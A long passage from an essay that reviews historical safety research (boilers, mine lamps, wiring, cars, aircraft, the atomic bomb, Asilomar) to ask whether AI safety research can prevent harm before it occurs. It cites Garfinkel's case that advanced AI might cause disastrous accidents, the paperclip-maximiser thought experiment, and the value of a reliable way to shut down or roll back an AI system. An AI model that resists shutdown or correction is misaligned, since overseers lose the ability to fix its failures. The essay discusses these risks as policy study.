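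The regression does not support the suggestion about research, because none of its variables measures research. The 16 per cent annual fall includes the effect of every gradual change, such as better workmanship and fewer owners per boat, which may have given each owner more reason to supervise the crew. Langlois and colleagues themselves emphasise the many small improvements by unknown craftsmen. Builders and crews also knew from experience that low water was dangerous, so they did not need the Institute's theory to see the value of a better pump.

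If the Patent Office report had quickly made boats safer, the explosion rate should have fallen soon after 1849. Langlois and colleagues ran versions of their model with the change beginning in 1848 or 1850 rather than 1852, and found no statistically significant effect for either date. The unadjusted rate also fell mostly after 1852, averaging 0.0091 in 1846–48, 0.0078 in 1850–52 and 0.0031 in 1853–55. The research may still have helped, because knowledge that spread slowly from one workshop to another would have no clear starting date, and the model would count its effect as part of the general trend.

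One direct product of the research failed. Bache had proposed a better way to use the alloy that melted in an overheated boiler, and the inventor Cadwallader Evans developed a similar device, the Evans Patent Safety Guard, to warn the crew. By 1855 the Treasury had installed it on hundreds of steamboats, but Bernhardt reports that it apparently did not work well. Engineers called it "humbug" and resented losing control of their machinery, and the government abandoned it by the early 1860s.

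Congress also didn't need the research to discover the most promising parts of the second law. In 1817, a panel appointed by Philadelphia's city council had already recommended testing boilers under pressure, much as gunsmiths tested gun barrels, and fitting each boiler with two safety valves, one of them locked. Pennsylvania's legislature ignored the advice, but Congress made both measures compulsory in 1852.

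Research may still have helped bring about the law. *Gently Down the Stream* (2002) lists disagreement over the causes of explosions among the obstacles to regulation, along with opposition from owners and doubts about whether Congress had the power to interfere. The experiments ruled out some wrong theories, and the Institute gave Congress a detailed proposal. But the House did not act on that proposal until the Moselle exploded, and White argues that fear of sudden, random death, rather than any change in American ideals, produced the regulation. That suggests some law would have passed even without the research. With worse information, Congress might have passed a worse law, but nobody can say how much worse.

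Later history also suggests that knowledge was not enough. The law of 1852 covered steamboats but not factory boilers or locomotives, which went on exploding. Britain began to enforce high standards for boilers in the late nineteenth century. In 1905 boiler explosions killed 14 people there and 383 in the United States, which had only about twice the population. American factory owners could read the same science as British ones. But without knowing how many boilers each country used, we can't tell how much of the difference in deaths was due to enforcement.

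For premise 4, this history is encouraging about deliberate effort but inconclusive about research. A funder in 1830 who wanted to save lives might have done more good by campaigning for the annual pressure test, which experts already knew about, than by paying for experiments. But this was harder to see at the time, because engineers disagreed about whether pressure, hydrogen or something else caused the explosions, and a pressure test would have done little good if hydrogen had been the main cause.

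### Boilers and software

In *High-Pressure Steam Engines and Computer Software*, Leveson (1992; a version appeared in the magazine *Computer* in 1994) drew on this history to warn engineers who were using computers to control dangerous machines. She argued that boiler design had lagged behind the engines they powered, and that software methods were lagging behind computer hardware. In both cases, demand for skilled people had outgrown the supply, and after an accident people blamed the operators more often than the designers.

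Her main conclusion was that software engineers needed a better scientific understanding of why accidents happen. She wrote that early safety valves and melting plugs had disappointed their inventors because nobody fully understood what went on inside a boiler. She saw a similar mistake in having several teams write the same program separately and the computer adopt the majority answer. Engineers had borrowed this technique from hardware, where it protects against parts that break at random. It works for software only if different programmers make different mistakes, and experiments had cast doubt on that.

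Leveson did not want to stop engineers from using computers, but she recommended simple designs, proper training and caution about removing older protections. The makers of the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, had replaced its hardware safety locks with software, and the machine then gave patients massive overdoses. She thought regulation was inevitable if the profession did not improve its own standards, but she worried that bad rules could slow progress or even increase risk. Many people blamed Britain's strict electrical regulations for the slow spread of electricity there, although British engineers replied that the Americans' faster progress had led to more accidents.

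The record of the western rivers only partly supports her emphasis on science. Leveson's *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* repeats the comparison and says that accident rates fell rapidly only after engineers came to understand how boilers generate steam, well after the middle of the century. But on the rivers the explosion rate had already fallen by almost 90 per cent between 1825–27 and 1849–51, and it fell sharply again in 1853. Better construction and testing made boilers much safer before people fully understood them.

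Software engineers cannot copy the most useful of those tests. A boiler that withstands one and a half times its working pressure will very probably hold at its normal pressure, at least until the metal deteriorates. Software has no comparable safety margin. A program that handles a difficult case correctly may still fail on an easier one, because a wrong instruction can matter in one situation and not in another. Backup software would not have saved the Mars Polar Lander, and Leveson points out in the same paper that backups can create new faults. When NASA tested an experimental aircraft with two versions of its control program, all the software problems came from the system that managed the two versions.

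The other difference is how much harm accidents can do while engineers learn from them. Steamboat builders had decades to learn from their failures, and even the Moselle explosion, one of the worst, destroyed only one boat. In her 1992 paper, Leveson noted that computers were beginning to control systems in which even a few accidents could be disastrous, and she later wrote that engineers must put more effort into preventing the first accident.

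## What did safety research achieve in mines, electricity, cars and aircraft?

On the western rivers, a law probably saved more lives than the experiments did. Research looks more useful for coal mines, electric wiring, cars and airliners. All four became safer while someone was funding research into why they killed people, though some of the improvement would have happened anyway.

### The miners' safety lamp

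Coal seams release methane, which miners called firedamp, and a candle can ignite it. On 25 May 1812 an explosion at Felling colliery, near Gateshead, killed 92 men and boys. A lawyer who had seen the funeral procession prompted the founding of a society to prevent such accidents (James 2015, *Safety Underground*). The society never raised the prize money it had planned to offer, but in 1815 it persuaded the chemist Humphry Davy, of the Royal Institution in London, to work on the problem.

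Davy and his assistant Michael Faraday began experiments that October. They wanted to let light out of the lamp while cooling the escaping hot gas below the temperature that ignites firedamp. They first used narrow tubes, and by the end of December they had found that a cylinder of wire gauze around the flame also worked. The lamp passed its first underground test on 9 January 1816. Mine owners later rewarded Davy with silver plate worth £2,500. He did not patent the lamp, partly because he feared a challenge.

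George Stephenson, a colliery engineer without scientific training, had been developing his own safety lamp since September 1815, almost certainly independently of Davy. So Davy's research probably made little difference. Without it, miners would still have had a safety lamp at about the same time, though perhaps fewer would have used one.

In the north-east coalfield, deaths per million tons of coal rose steeply before 1815 and fell just as steeply afterwards, according to James. But deaths per ton can fall while each miner's risk of dying stays the same, if each miner digs more coal.

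James confirms that the lamps let owners work deeper seams, where there was more firedamp. A parliamentary committee reported in 1835 that accidents had increased since the lamp arrived. In the same year an explosion at Wallsend killed 102 people, and a mining engineer told the inquest that miners could work the seam only with a Davy lamp. Scientific American's *English Mine Explosions* (1853) blamed the men for burning candles beside the lamp or letting its gauze clog with dirt. That article is weak evidence, because it repeats a claim that explosions killed 900 people in 21 weeks of 1852, while accidents of every kind killed only about 1,000 British coal miners in a typical year.

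Owners therefore seem to have used the lamp partly to mine more coal rather than to make mining safer. They chose to open the gassy seams, and the miners bore the risk. The lamp probably still made gassy mines safer, since the historian P. E. H. Hair credits technology with reducing deaths in them before 1850.

### European mines after 1850

Murray and Silvestre's *Small-scale technologies and European coal mine safety, 1850–1900* has better figures for the later period. Accidental deaths per 10,000 coal workers fell from 41.7 in 1854 to 12.0 in 1903 in Britain, and from 38.7 in 1853 to 10.2 in 1901 in France. Belgium's rate halved. Prussia's rose from 16.4 in 1852 to 19.2 in 1903, although it had begun to decline in the 1880s.

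By then governments were paying for much of the research. France, Belgium and Prussia built permanent stations to test lamps and explosives, and mining journals spread the results to other countries. Some of this work improved on the first lamps, which their inventors had designed for still air. When mines installed large fans, the draught blew these lamps out. The miner then had to walk as far as three miles to a lamp shop or risk relighting the lamp where he stood. The Belgian engineer Mathieu-Louis Mueseler designed a lamp that stayed alight in a slight breeze, and Belgium made it compulsory in 1851 after a government commission investigated.

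Murray and Silvestre think that many small inventions of this kind did at least as much as inspection laws. In Britain, the overall death rate had fallen by more than half before effective inspection began in 1872, and it rose in the next few years. Their regression on 54 years of French and Prussian data also linked more ventilation fans to fewer deaths from explosions, but the size of the effect is hard to believe. In one version of the model, each extra fan prevented 0.15 deaths per 10,000 workers. The Ruhr went from 20 fans in 1871 to 316 in 1900, so its new fans would have prevented 44 deaths per 10,000, but explosions killed only 3.6 per 10,000 in an average year in Prussia. The model offsets this with a harmful effect of rising output that is nearly as large. Fans and output grew together, so the data probably cannot separate their effects.

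The timing is better evidence than the regression, but it does not separate the effect of research from that of law as clearly as Murray and Silvestre suggest. Belgian mines used Mueseler's lamp because the government ordered them to. Mine owners could also ignore good advice when nobody forced them to follow it. After an explosion at Haswell colliery killed 95 people in 1844, Faraday and the geologist Charles Lyell recommended conduits to draw off firedamp. The proposal would have been expensive, and the government shelved it.

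Research could also mislead. In the early 1880s two French scientists, Mallard and Le Chatelier, claimed that coal dust could not explode without firedamp. Prussian experiments soon showed that some kinds of dust could, but French investigators kept accepting the claim for decades because of the two men's reputations. In 1906 a coal dust explosion at Courrières killed 1,099 miners.

American miners benefited less from what Europeans had learned. Fishback, in *Underground accidents in the bituminous coal industry*, puts their death rate in 1906 at 19.3 per 10 million hours worked, or about 39 deaths a year per 10,000 people working 2,000 hours each. That is roughly three times the British rate in 1903, though the British figure includes safer jobs above ground. *History of Workplace Safety in the United States, 1880-1970* attributes the difference to American mining methods, which suited thick,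 shallow seams. Miners worked in separate rooms that were hard to supervise, used a lot of explosive and were mostly paid by the ton.

### Electric wiring

Electric light reached American cities in the 1880s, when there were hardly any rules for installing it. Overloaded or badly joined wires started fires, and high-voltage overhead wires killed people who touched them.

Insurers had to pay for electrical fires, so they acted early. In 1881 the New York Board of Fire Underwriters, an association of insurers, published rules for wiring, and insurers charged less for buildings that followed them. In 1894 the engineer William Merrill, who had inspected the wiring at the Chicago World's Fair, used insurers' money to set up the laboratory that became Underwriters Laboratories. Its staff tested wires, switches and sockets, and from 1898 it published a list of products that had passed. Insurers,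 engineers and manufacturers agreed on a National Electrical Code in 1897, which many cities later wrote into law.

Private companies often underinvest in safety research because their competitors can use the results for free. The insurers avoided this problem by funding the research jointly. Lower premiums then gave building owners a reason to buy approved equipment, even where no law required it.

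But fire insurers lost no money when a lineman was electrocuted. In the 1880s they approved wire wrapped in painted cotton, which resisted fire but gave little protection against shock, especially in the rain. Electricians called it "undertaker's wire". New York State had ordered companies to bury their wires in big cities, but the companies fought the order in court. In October 1889 a lineman named John Feeks was electrocuted among the wires above a Manhattan street, in front of a lunchtime crowd, and the city began to cut the wires down. Thomas Edison, who sold direct current, said burying the wires would only move the deaths indoors, and wanted to ban his competitors' alternating current instead.

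Protection against shock at home came much later. From the 1940s Charles Dalziel, an engineer at the University of California, Berkeley, measured how much current it took to lock volunteers' muscles so that they could not let go of a wire. He used the results to design a switch that cuts the power when a few thousandths of an ampere leak out of the circuit, perhaps through a person. The Code began to require such switches around 1970, first near swimming pools.

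Nobody can say with confidence how many fires the early tests prevented, because there seems to be no reliable data on electrical fires per wired building before and after the rules.

### Crash research and the 1966 law

Hugh DeHaven survived an air crash as a trainee pilot in the First World War and later wanted to know why some people live through crashes that kill others. In 1942 he published a study of people who had survived falls of 50 to 150 feet. It showed that the body can withstand great force if the force is spread over time and a large area. His group at Cornell University then applied the idea to vehicles, with money from the armed forces and later from the Public Health Service, Ford and Chrysler. The group found that car doors often burst open in a crash and that people thrown out were much more likely to die. In 1959 Volvo introduced a seat belt across the lap and chest, designed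 by its engineer Nils Bohlin, and let other manufacturers use the patent.

Few American drivers benefited at first. Ford advertised safety features in 1956, but much of the industry concluded that safety did not sell. Congress passed the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act in 1966, a year after Ralph Nader's book *Unsafe at Any Speed* attacked the manufacturers. The first standards under the Act required seat belts, stronger door latches and steering columns that collapse instead of spearing the driver. But in the early 1980s only about one driver in seven wore a belt. Most started wearing one after states made belts compulsory, beginning with New York in 1984, and by 2019 about 90 per cent did.

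| Year | US road deaths per million vehicle-miles |
|---|---|
| 1923–27 | 0.182 |
| 1943–47 | 0.105 |
| 1957 | 0.060 |
| 1967 | 0.055 |
| 1977 | 0.034 |
| 1987 | 0.026 |
| 1997 | 0.016 |
| 2007 | 0.014 |
| 2014 | 0.011 |
| 2021 | 0.014 |
| 2024 | 0.012 |

The figures up to 1987 come from the National Safety Council, as reported by Langlois and colleagues. The later figures are federal and use a slightly narrower definition, under which the 1987 figure would be 0.024.

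The death rate fell by about 2.8 per cent a year between the mid-1920s and 1967, without any federal standards, but the decline had slowed to 0.8 per cent a year in the last ten years of that period. In the ten years after 1967, the rate fell by 4.8 per cent a year. This timing suggests that the law helped, but the 1973 oil crisis and the national speed limit of 55 miles per hour that followed must have helped too. Better roads and better treatment of the injured also reduced deaths throughout the century.

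### How officials count the lives saved

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which sets the standards, starts its estimates from the people who died. Suppose that a device reduces the risk of death in a crash by a fraction e, and that D people died although they had it. Without the device, D/(1 − e) of the same group would have died, so the number saved is:

D/(1 − e) − D = D × e/(1 − e)

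The agency estimates that seat belts reduce the risk of death for people in the front of a car by about 45 per cent. For every 100 belted people who died in front seats, the formula therefore implies that belts saved 82 others.

NHTSA (2015) added up such estimates for each device and concluded that vehicle safety technology saved 613,501 lives between 1960 and 2012, nearly half of them in the last ten years. Seat belts accounted for 329,715 of these, according to The Regulatory Review's *Safety Standards Make an Impact* (2015). NHTSA's later announcement, *50 Years of Vehicle Safety Standards Saved Hundreds of Thousands of Lives*, gives more than 860,000 for 1968 to 2019, including about 40,000 in 2019 alone. Even if those 40,000 people had also died, the death rate in 2019 would have been about 0.023 per million miles, less than half the 1967 rate. So, on the agency's own figures, something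 other than vehicle technology must also have made driving much safer.

These figures are estimates. Jensen quotes the agency's admission that no database has all the information needed for an exact count. The figures also measure the effect of the technology rather than of the law, because they include devices that manufacturers installed before the law required them.

In *Historical Analysis of Costs and Benefits of FMVSS for Passenger Cars*, Simons, Blincoe and Kahane (2024) try to separate the effect of US safety standards from that of features manufacturers fitted voluntarily. They estimate that safety features cost $1.05 trillion between 1968 and 2019, including fuel for the extra weight, and brought benefits worth $17.3 trillion, or $3.7 trillion without the value placed on lost quality of life. They attribute 63 per cent of the $17.3 trillion to the standards and 37 per cent to the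 voluntary features. The split is uncertain, since a manufacturer may add a feature "voluntarily" because it expects a rule. But it suggests that the market would have provided a good deal of safety without the law, though much less than Americans got with it.

### Peltzman's objection

The formula assumes that people would have had the same crashes without the devices. The economist Sam Peltzman denied this in a 1975 article in the *Journal of Political Economy*. He argued that a driver who feels safer will drive faster or less carefully, because doing so saves time and has become less dangerous.

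A driver's risk of dying per mile is the chance of a crash multiplied by the chance that the crash is fatal. If safety devices such as seat belts reduce the second by 20 per cent, but drivers respond by taking risks that cause 25 per cent more crashes, their risk of dying does not change, because 0.8 × 1.25 = 1. The devices do not protect pedestrians, so the theory predicts that more pedestrians will die as crashes increase.

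Peltzman fitted a statistical model to American road death rates from 1947 to 1965, projected it to 1972 and compared the projection with the actual rate. Engineering studies implied that deaths would have been 20 per cent higher without the new safety devices, but he found that the actual rate was about what the earlier trend predicted. Fewer car occupants and more pedestrians died than he had projected. He concluded that drivers had cancelled out almost all the benefit.

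His projection assumed the model would hold for seven years, and it covered a period when many cars on the road predated the standards and few people wore belts. Later researchers used better data. In 1981 Leon Robertson compared cars built before and after the standards and found that fewer people died in the newer ones, with no increase in pedestrian deaths. In 1984 Robert Crandall and John Graham found some sign that drivers offset the benefits, but concluded that the standards had still saved many lives. Alma Cohen and Liran Einav studied state seat belt laws in 2003. They found no significant evidence that drivers became more careless, although the laws saved fewer lives than NHTSA's figures implied.

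Peltzman's theory fits the evidence better for some other devices. In 2006 Clifford Winston, Vikram Maheshri and Fred Mannering followed drivers in Washington State who acquired airbags and antilock brakes, and found no significant effect on collisions or injuries. Part of the difference may be that drivers can feel and use better brakes on every journey, while a stronger door latch is easy to forget. Overall, riskier driving seems to cancel some of the safety gained, but nowhere near all of it.

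### Aircraft

In 1954 two Comets, the first jet airliners, broke up over the Mediterranean within three months. The British government asked its research establishment at Farnborough to find out why. Engineers there put another Comet's fuselage in a tank and pumped water in and out to imitate the cabin pressure changes of each flight. They used water, as boiler inspectors did, so that a weak cabin would split rather than explode. The fuselage split after the equivalent of 3,057 flights, at a crack that had started near the corner of a window, where repeated bending had fatigued the metal. A public inquiry published the findings, so competing manufacturers learned from them too, and regulators tightened their requirements on metal fatigue.

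Wind shear, a sudden change in the wind, is an even clearer case. Under some thunderstorms, air rushes down and spreads out along the ground. A landing aircraft first meets a headwind, which lifts it, and then sinking air and a tailwind, which make it lose speed and height. NASA, the US space agency, found that wind shear had contributed to 26 major American accidents between 1964 and 1985, which killed 620 people. After a crash in New York in 1975, the meteorologist Tetsuya Fujita worked out what was happening, and publicly funded scientists confirmed his explanation with radar. Another crash, at Dallas in 1985, killed 137 people, and NASA and the aviation regulator then began a joint programme on how to warn pilots.

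Researchers first needed a measure of the danger. If a is the rate at which the tailwind increases, w the speed of the sinking air, V the aircraft's airspeed and g the acceleration due to gravity, they defined:

F = a/g + w/V

In still air, an aircraft can climb at a gradient equal to its spare thrust divided by its weight. Wind shear reduces that gradient by an amount called F. An airliner flying at 75 metres per second meets an F of about 0.17 if its tailwind grows by 1 metre per second every second and the air sinks at 5 metres per second. If its spare thrust at full power is 12 per cent of its weight, it will lose height or speed. In 1988 the US regulator ordered airlines to fit wind shear warning equipment. NASA pilots flew an instrumented Boeing 737 into storms with wind shear to test sensors that could measure F ahead of the aircraft. A 1994 crash at Charlotte is usually considered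 the last major American airline accident caused by wind shear.

Flying has become much safer. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra calculated in 2024 that, worldwide, an airline passenger's chance of dying in an accident or attack fell from one in 350,000 per boarding in 1968–77 to one in 13.7 million in 2018–22. They counted boardings instead of miles because most of the danger is near take-off and landing, so longer flights would lower the rate per mile without making any flight safer. Langlois and colleagues mention that people thought airline safety was getting worse in the 1980s, when it was improving.

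Research accounts for only part of this improvement. Airlines bought jet engines because they were fast and economical, and they turned out to be much more reliable than the piston engines they replaced. Airlines also have a commercial reason to prevent crashes, since they lose customers after them. But accident investigation is an unusually direct way for research to change practice. Under a 1951 international agreement, investigators look for causes rather than assign blame, and they share their findings. Since 1976, American pilots have also been able to report near misses to NASA with some protection from punishment.

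The system still fails when nobody acts on the data it collects. In January 2025 an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington's Reagan airport, killing 67 people. Investigators then found that the regulator already had data on more than 15,000 occasions in about three years when helicopters and airliners had come close to each other there.

### What effective research had in common

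| Case | Who paid | Why people adopted the result | Change in the rate | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety lamp, 1815 | Royal Institution, with a later reward from mine owners | Owners could work gassier seams | Deaths per ton fell in the north-east | More coal per miner; Stephenson's lamp |
| European mines, 1850–1903 | Governments, inventors | Laws on lamps; steadier production | Deaths per worker down 71 per cent in Britain, up 17 per cent in Prussia | Inspection, accident insurance, geology |
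| Electric wiring, from 1881 | Fire insurers | Lower premiums, then city laws | Unknown | Better manufacturing |
| Cars, 1967–2024 | Armed forces, government, manufacturers | Federal standards, seat belt laws | Deaths per mile down nearly 80 per cent | Roads, speed limits, medical care |
| Airliners, 1968–2022 | Governments | Regulators' orders; fear of losing customers | Deaths per boarding down 97 per cent | Jet engines, air traffic control |

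Research worked best on a failure people had already seen and could describe, such as a burst cabin or a door that flew open. The results also had to reach the people who could use them, and open patents, test lists and published inquiries helped with this. Finally, those people needed a reason to adopt the results, either a legal requirement or a financial saving. This last condition was missing most often. There was sound advice to use seat belts, buried wires and firedamp conduits for years before most people followed it. These conditions are drawn from the same few cases they explain, so they are a reasonable but untested hypothesis.

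The returns are harder to compare. The ratio of about 16 to 1 estimated by Simons and colleagues is the return on safety features, not on research. Their costs leave out the crash research and the campaigns that persuaded people to wear belts. To calculate a return on research, we would need its full cost, including the studies that led nowhere, and the number of lives that would have been lost without it. No one has both figures for any of these technologies. The research was often cheap. Davy and Faraday took about three months, whereas car buyers and drivers paid $38 billion for safety features in 2019 alone. A small research budget can therefore have a very large effect, but only if other people pay the much larger cost of using the results.

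All these technologies are also famous partly because they became safer. Suppose that 80 per cent of dangerous technologies become safer within fifty years, whether or not anybody pays for research. A historian who looked for technologies with both safety research and a falling death rate would find plenty, even if the research had achieved nothing. To test whether research helped, we would need a list of research programmes drawn up when the programmes began. We would then have to follow all of them and compare the results with similar technologies that had no such programme. The list would include research on Prussian mines, which had a higher death rate in 1903 than in 1852 despite several government research stations.

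In 1930 a British government study found that about a quarter of the asbestos workers it examined had scarred lungs, and new rules on factory dust followed in 1931. Manufacturers kept selling asbestos and builders kept using it for most of the century. Britain did not ban the last kinds until 1999, and more than 2,000 people there still die each year of mesothelioma, a cancer that asbestos causes.

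## Could useful safety research have been done before the harm appeared?

The Franklin Institute studied boilers after many had burst, and the research on wiring, car crashes and wind shear also began after fires and deaths. People who want to fund AI safety research mostly want researchers to prevent harm that has not happened yet, which is harder. Premise 4 of the disorder argument assumes that researchers can do this.

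### Garfinkel's objection

In his 2018 talk *How sure are we about this AI stuff?*, Garfinkel examined what he called the intuitive argument for working on AI. Its premises are that our effects on future generations matter most, that technology will make the future very different, and that AI will probably change it more than most technologies. He largely accepted all three but denied that they show anyone ought to work on AI. Electricity, the steam engine, the wheel and steel changed the world enormously, yet it is hard to think of anything an individual could have done early on to have a lasting and foreseeably good effect. An Englishman in 1780 who wanted industry to turn out well for people living today would have had no clear way to achieve that.

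Garfinkel said we should look for leverage instead of importance. People have leverage over an outcome if it could go either way, it will last, and they can tell in advance which way would be better.

This is a demanding standard because his audience cared chiefly about the very long run. From that perspective, which he called somewhat callous, even a mid-sized war might not matter enough. The disorder argument has a lower standard, since research that reduces deaths or lost livelihoods during a transition has some value even if it makes no difference two centuries later.

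By this lower standard, useful work was possible in England in the 1780s. In 1784 fever broke out at a cotton mill in Radcliffe, near Manchester, and the magistrates asked a group of doctors led by Thomas Percival to investigate. The doctors could not tell where the fever had come from, but they objected to the children's long hours and night work. The magistrates then decided not to let parishes apprentice children to mills that worked them at night or more than ten hours a day. Parliament passed a similar law in 1802, though hardly anyone enforced it.

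Percival's work probably helped some children, but he began it only after they had fallen ill. He also could not have done anything for the handloom weavers in 1780, because their wages were about to rise and Edmund Cartwright did not patent his first power loom until 1785.

Garfinkel also considered three more specific reasons for concern: AI might make war more likely, people might make irreversible decisions about it, and advanced systems might cause disastrous accidents. He found these plausible but thinly argued. Much of the writing about accidents relied on thought experiments, such as a machine told to make as many paperclips as possible that uses up the world's resources doing so. He was still fairly optimistic about safety work, because no other cause offered much assurance of lasting benefit either and AI safety was extraordinarily neglected. He guessed that fewer than a hundred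 people in the world were working on its technical or political problems with the very long run in mind.

An extra researcher can be expected to achieve more in a neglected field, because the first people in it can choose the most promising problems, but only if there are promising problems to work on. Nobody was studying the effects of power looms in 1780, and a researcher who wanted to would have had nothing to study, because the power loom had not yet been invented.

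### The Collingridge dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British technology policy scholar David Collingridge described the general difficulty, now called the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is new, people can change it easily but do not know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so much of the economy depends on it that changing it is slow and expensive. One of his examples was an early twentieth-century British royal commission that thought the most serious problem with cars was the dust they threw up from untarred roads.

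Leaded petrol fits the second half of the dilemma better than the first. American companies began selling it in 1923, because lead stopped engines from knocking. By the 1970s, when the government began to phase it out, manufacturers had designed engines and refineries around it, and the United States did not finish banning it for road vehicles until 1996. But some people had foreseen the harm. Several workers who made the additive died of lead poisoning in 1924, and the following year the physiologist Yandell Henderson warned that exhaust fumes would slowly poison the public. An official committee found no proof of this, and sales went on. The main obstacle in 1925 was that those who suspected the danger could not prove it.

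Collingridge recommended choosing technologies that people can easily correct if they turn out badly. He did not think better forecasting would solve the problem. Some safety research also aims to make technology easier to correct, and it does not require anyone to predict a particular harm. A reliable way to shut down an AI system, or to replace it with an earlier version, would be useful against many kinds of failure, including some nobody has thought of.

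People can also see further ahead when they understand the technology better. In July 1941 a British committee estimated that a bomb with 10 kg of uranium-235 would explode with the force of about 3,600 tons of TNT. *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022) reports that the Hiroshima bomb contained five or six times as much uranium-235 and exploded with about four times the predicted force. The forecast was impressive for one made four years ahead, but the committee underestimated the cost of the factory by a factor of more than 40.

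### Szilárd and the secrecy of fission

The Hungarian physicist Leó Szilárd foresaw the bomb even earlier. In 1933, before anyone knew that a uranium atom could split, he thought of a nuclear chain reaction, in which each reaction sets off more than one other. He patented the idea in 1934, and in 1936 he persuaded the British Admiralty to keep the patent secret.

Katja Grace studied Szilárd's efforts for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) to find out whether they were an example of successful foresight. MIRI's *New report* (2015) summarises her conclusions and says that nobody had independently checked them. It is unclear whether Szilárd wanted the patent to hide the idea or to interest the military, but it did neither.

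In January 1939 physicists learned that German chemists had split uranium, and Szilárd tried to stop his colleagues from publishing anything that would help Germany build a bomb. Enrico Fermi, in New York, reluctantly agreed, but Frédéric Joliot-Curie, in Paris, did not. In April Joliot-Curie's team published measurements showing that splitting uranium released enough neutrons for a chain reaction, and a week later the Germans held a secret meeting on the subject. MIRI holds that this publication led several countries to start nuclear weapons programmes. But the idea of a chain reaction came easily once physicists knew about fission. Ord reports that Fermi, Joliot-Curie and Robert Oppenheimer all thought of it independently within about a week, so withholding the Paris results would probably not have kept the secret for long.

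Szilárd had more success later. He persuaded Fermi not to publish his finding that graphite was good at slowing neutrons in a reactor. The Germans had measured graphite wrongly, so they relied on heavy water instead, mostly from a Norwegian plant that the Allies repeatedly sabotaged. In 1940 Szilárd also persuaded the physicist Louis Turner to hold back a paper on how to make plutonium.

It is hard to tell how much this secrecy achieved. The Germans seem to have missed accurate measurements of graphite that Soviet physicists published in a prominent American journal, so they might have missed Fermi's paper as well. German physicists also worked out that a plutonium bomb was possible about two months after Turner wrote to Szilárd. The secrecy also tipped off the Soviets, who guessed that the Americans were building a bomb when well-known physicists stopped publishing.

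MIRI's summary concludes that Szilárd probably slowed the German project, but that this may not have mattered much because the project was far behind for other reasons. Hatz describes Grace's verdict as limited or ambiguous success at best. MIRI has an interest in showing that early action works, which makes this lukewarm conclusion more believable.

Szilárd's most famous effort was meant to speed up research. In August 1939 he and Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt that Germany might build a bomb. Roosevelt set up a committee, but it made little progress, and the large American programme began only after British scientists pressed their own results on the Americans. Einstein later said he would have done nothing if he had known the Germans would fail. Szilárd was right about the danger and reasonable in fearing Germany, but he slightly encouraged the country that built and used the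 bomb. Early action can therefore be useless or harmful even when the person taking it has predicted the technology correctly.

### The calculation of 1942

None of these efforts was safety research in the ordinary sense, since Szilárd was trying to control who knew what. But physicists on the American programme did do such research before the harm could occur. In the summer of 1942, Edward Teller realised that a nuclear explosion would be hotter than anything that had ever existed on Earth. In theory, the heat might set off a reaction in the air or the sea that would spread around the world. Oppenheimer took this seriously enough to tell his superior, Arthur Compton, who thought it would be better to accept Nazi rule than to run such a risk. The group did more calculations and concluded that the reaction could not sustain itself. It had seemed possible only because Teller had made very cautious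 assumptions.

Useful safety research can sometimes be done in advance. Three years before the first nuclear test, physicists calculated, at very little cost, whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere. The work saved no lives, because the danger was not real, but they needed to know that before they exploded anything. They could find out because the question was precise and they understood the physics well enough to attempt an answer, whereas an Englishman trying to foresee the harms of industrialization in 1780 had neither advantage.

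Ord is less comfortable with how they did it, because wartime secrecy kept outsiders from checking the calculations and the scientists had a strong motive to conclude that the bomb was safe to build. Their successors made a serious mistake in a similar calculation. In the United States' 1954 Castle Bravo test, a hydrogen bomb exploded with three times the predicted force because its designers had assumed that one form of the lithium in it would not contribute to the explosion.

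### Asilomar

Biologists tried to prevent a new kind of harm in the 1970s, with much less theory to guide them. They had learned to make recombinant DNA by joining pieces of DNA from different organisms. In 1972 Paul Berg's group at Stanford joined DNA from a virus that can cause cancer to DNA from *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The group planned to put the combined DNA into *E. coli*, but Berg decided not to go on after another scientist, Bob Pollack, objected.

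In July 1974 a committee under Berg asked scientists everywhere to suspend certain experiments, and all of them did. The following February, scientists met at Asilomar, in California, and agreed that the work could resume under safety guidelines, which required stricter containment for riskier experiments and postponed a few. The National Institutes of Health, which funds much American medical research, made the guidelines a condition of its grants, and companies followed them voluntarily.

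Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, writes that the measures "proved effective". They certainly changed what scientists did. But Grace (2015), in *The Asilomar Conference*, doubts that they averted any disaster, since the dangers turned out to be almost non-existent. Experts still disagree about whether the scientists should have known this in 1975. Even if the danger was small, they may have been right to stop, because a delay of several months does little harm compared with even a small chance of a new epidemic.

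It is also uncertain whether the precautions would have worked if the danger had been real. Biologists developed strains of *E. coli* that were supposed to die outside the laboratory, but these proved hardier than people had believed. Grace uses an example to show why the size of the danger matters. If a dangerous organism escapes about once a month and causes stomach aches, precautions that halve the rate of escape will also halve the number of stomach aches. If a single escape would destroy civilisation, the same precautions would delay the destruction by about a month.

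Asilomar also improved laboratory safety in general. Many of the scientists who had rushed into the field had no training in handling microbes, and the guidelines forced them to learn. MIRI's *New report* (2015) on the conference adds that it plausibly averted government regulation, which may have been good or bad. David Baltimore, one of the organisers, thinks worry about engineered weapons probably drew attention away from natural germs, which he considers more dangerous as weapons.

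Asilomar does not show that people can prepare for distant dangers. The experiments it considered were ready to run, and Baltimore says that participants spent little time on anything more than five years away. The organisers deliberately left out biological weapons and the genetic engineering of people.

Grace chose Asilomar partly to test a doubt about AI safety work. Alexander Berger of GiveWell, a charity evaluator, had suggested several features that made such work look unpromising. Szilárd's patent has more of these features than Asilomar does.

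| Feature of AI safety work that makes success look unlikely | Szilárd's patent, 1934 | Asilomar, 1975 |
|---|---|---|
| The danger is unlike earlier ones | Mostly | Partly |
| Few leading scientists are worried | Yes | No |
| The prediction is complicated | Yes | Yes |
| The response is useful only if the danger is real | Mostly | Mostly, apart from better laboratory safety |
| There is little chance to learn from results | Yes | Yes |
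| Work begins at least 15 years ahead | Perhaps; the bomb came after 11 | No |

AI Impacts' *Examples of early action on risks* (2016) lists only four past efforts that fit this description at all well. Three are Szilárd's, and the fourth is a novel about atomic war that H. G. Wells published in 1914. All four concern the same weapon, and they are too few and too similar to show how often such efforts succeed. Most may fail, or hardly anybody may try.

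### Leaks and the last moment

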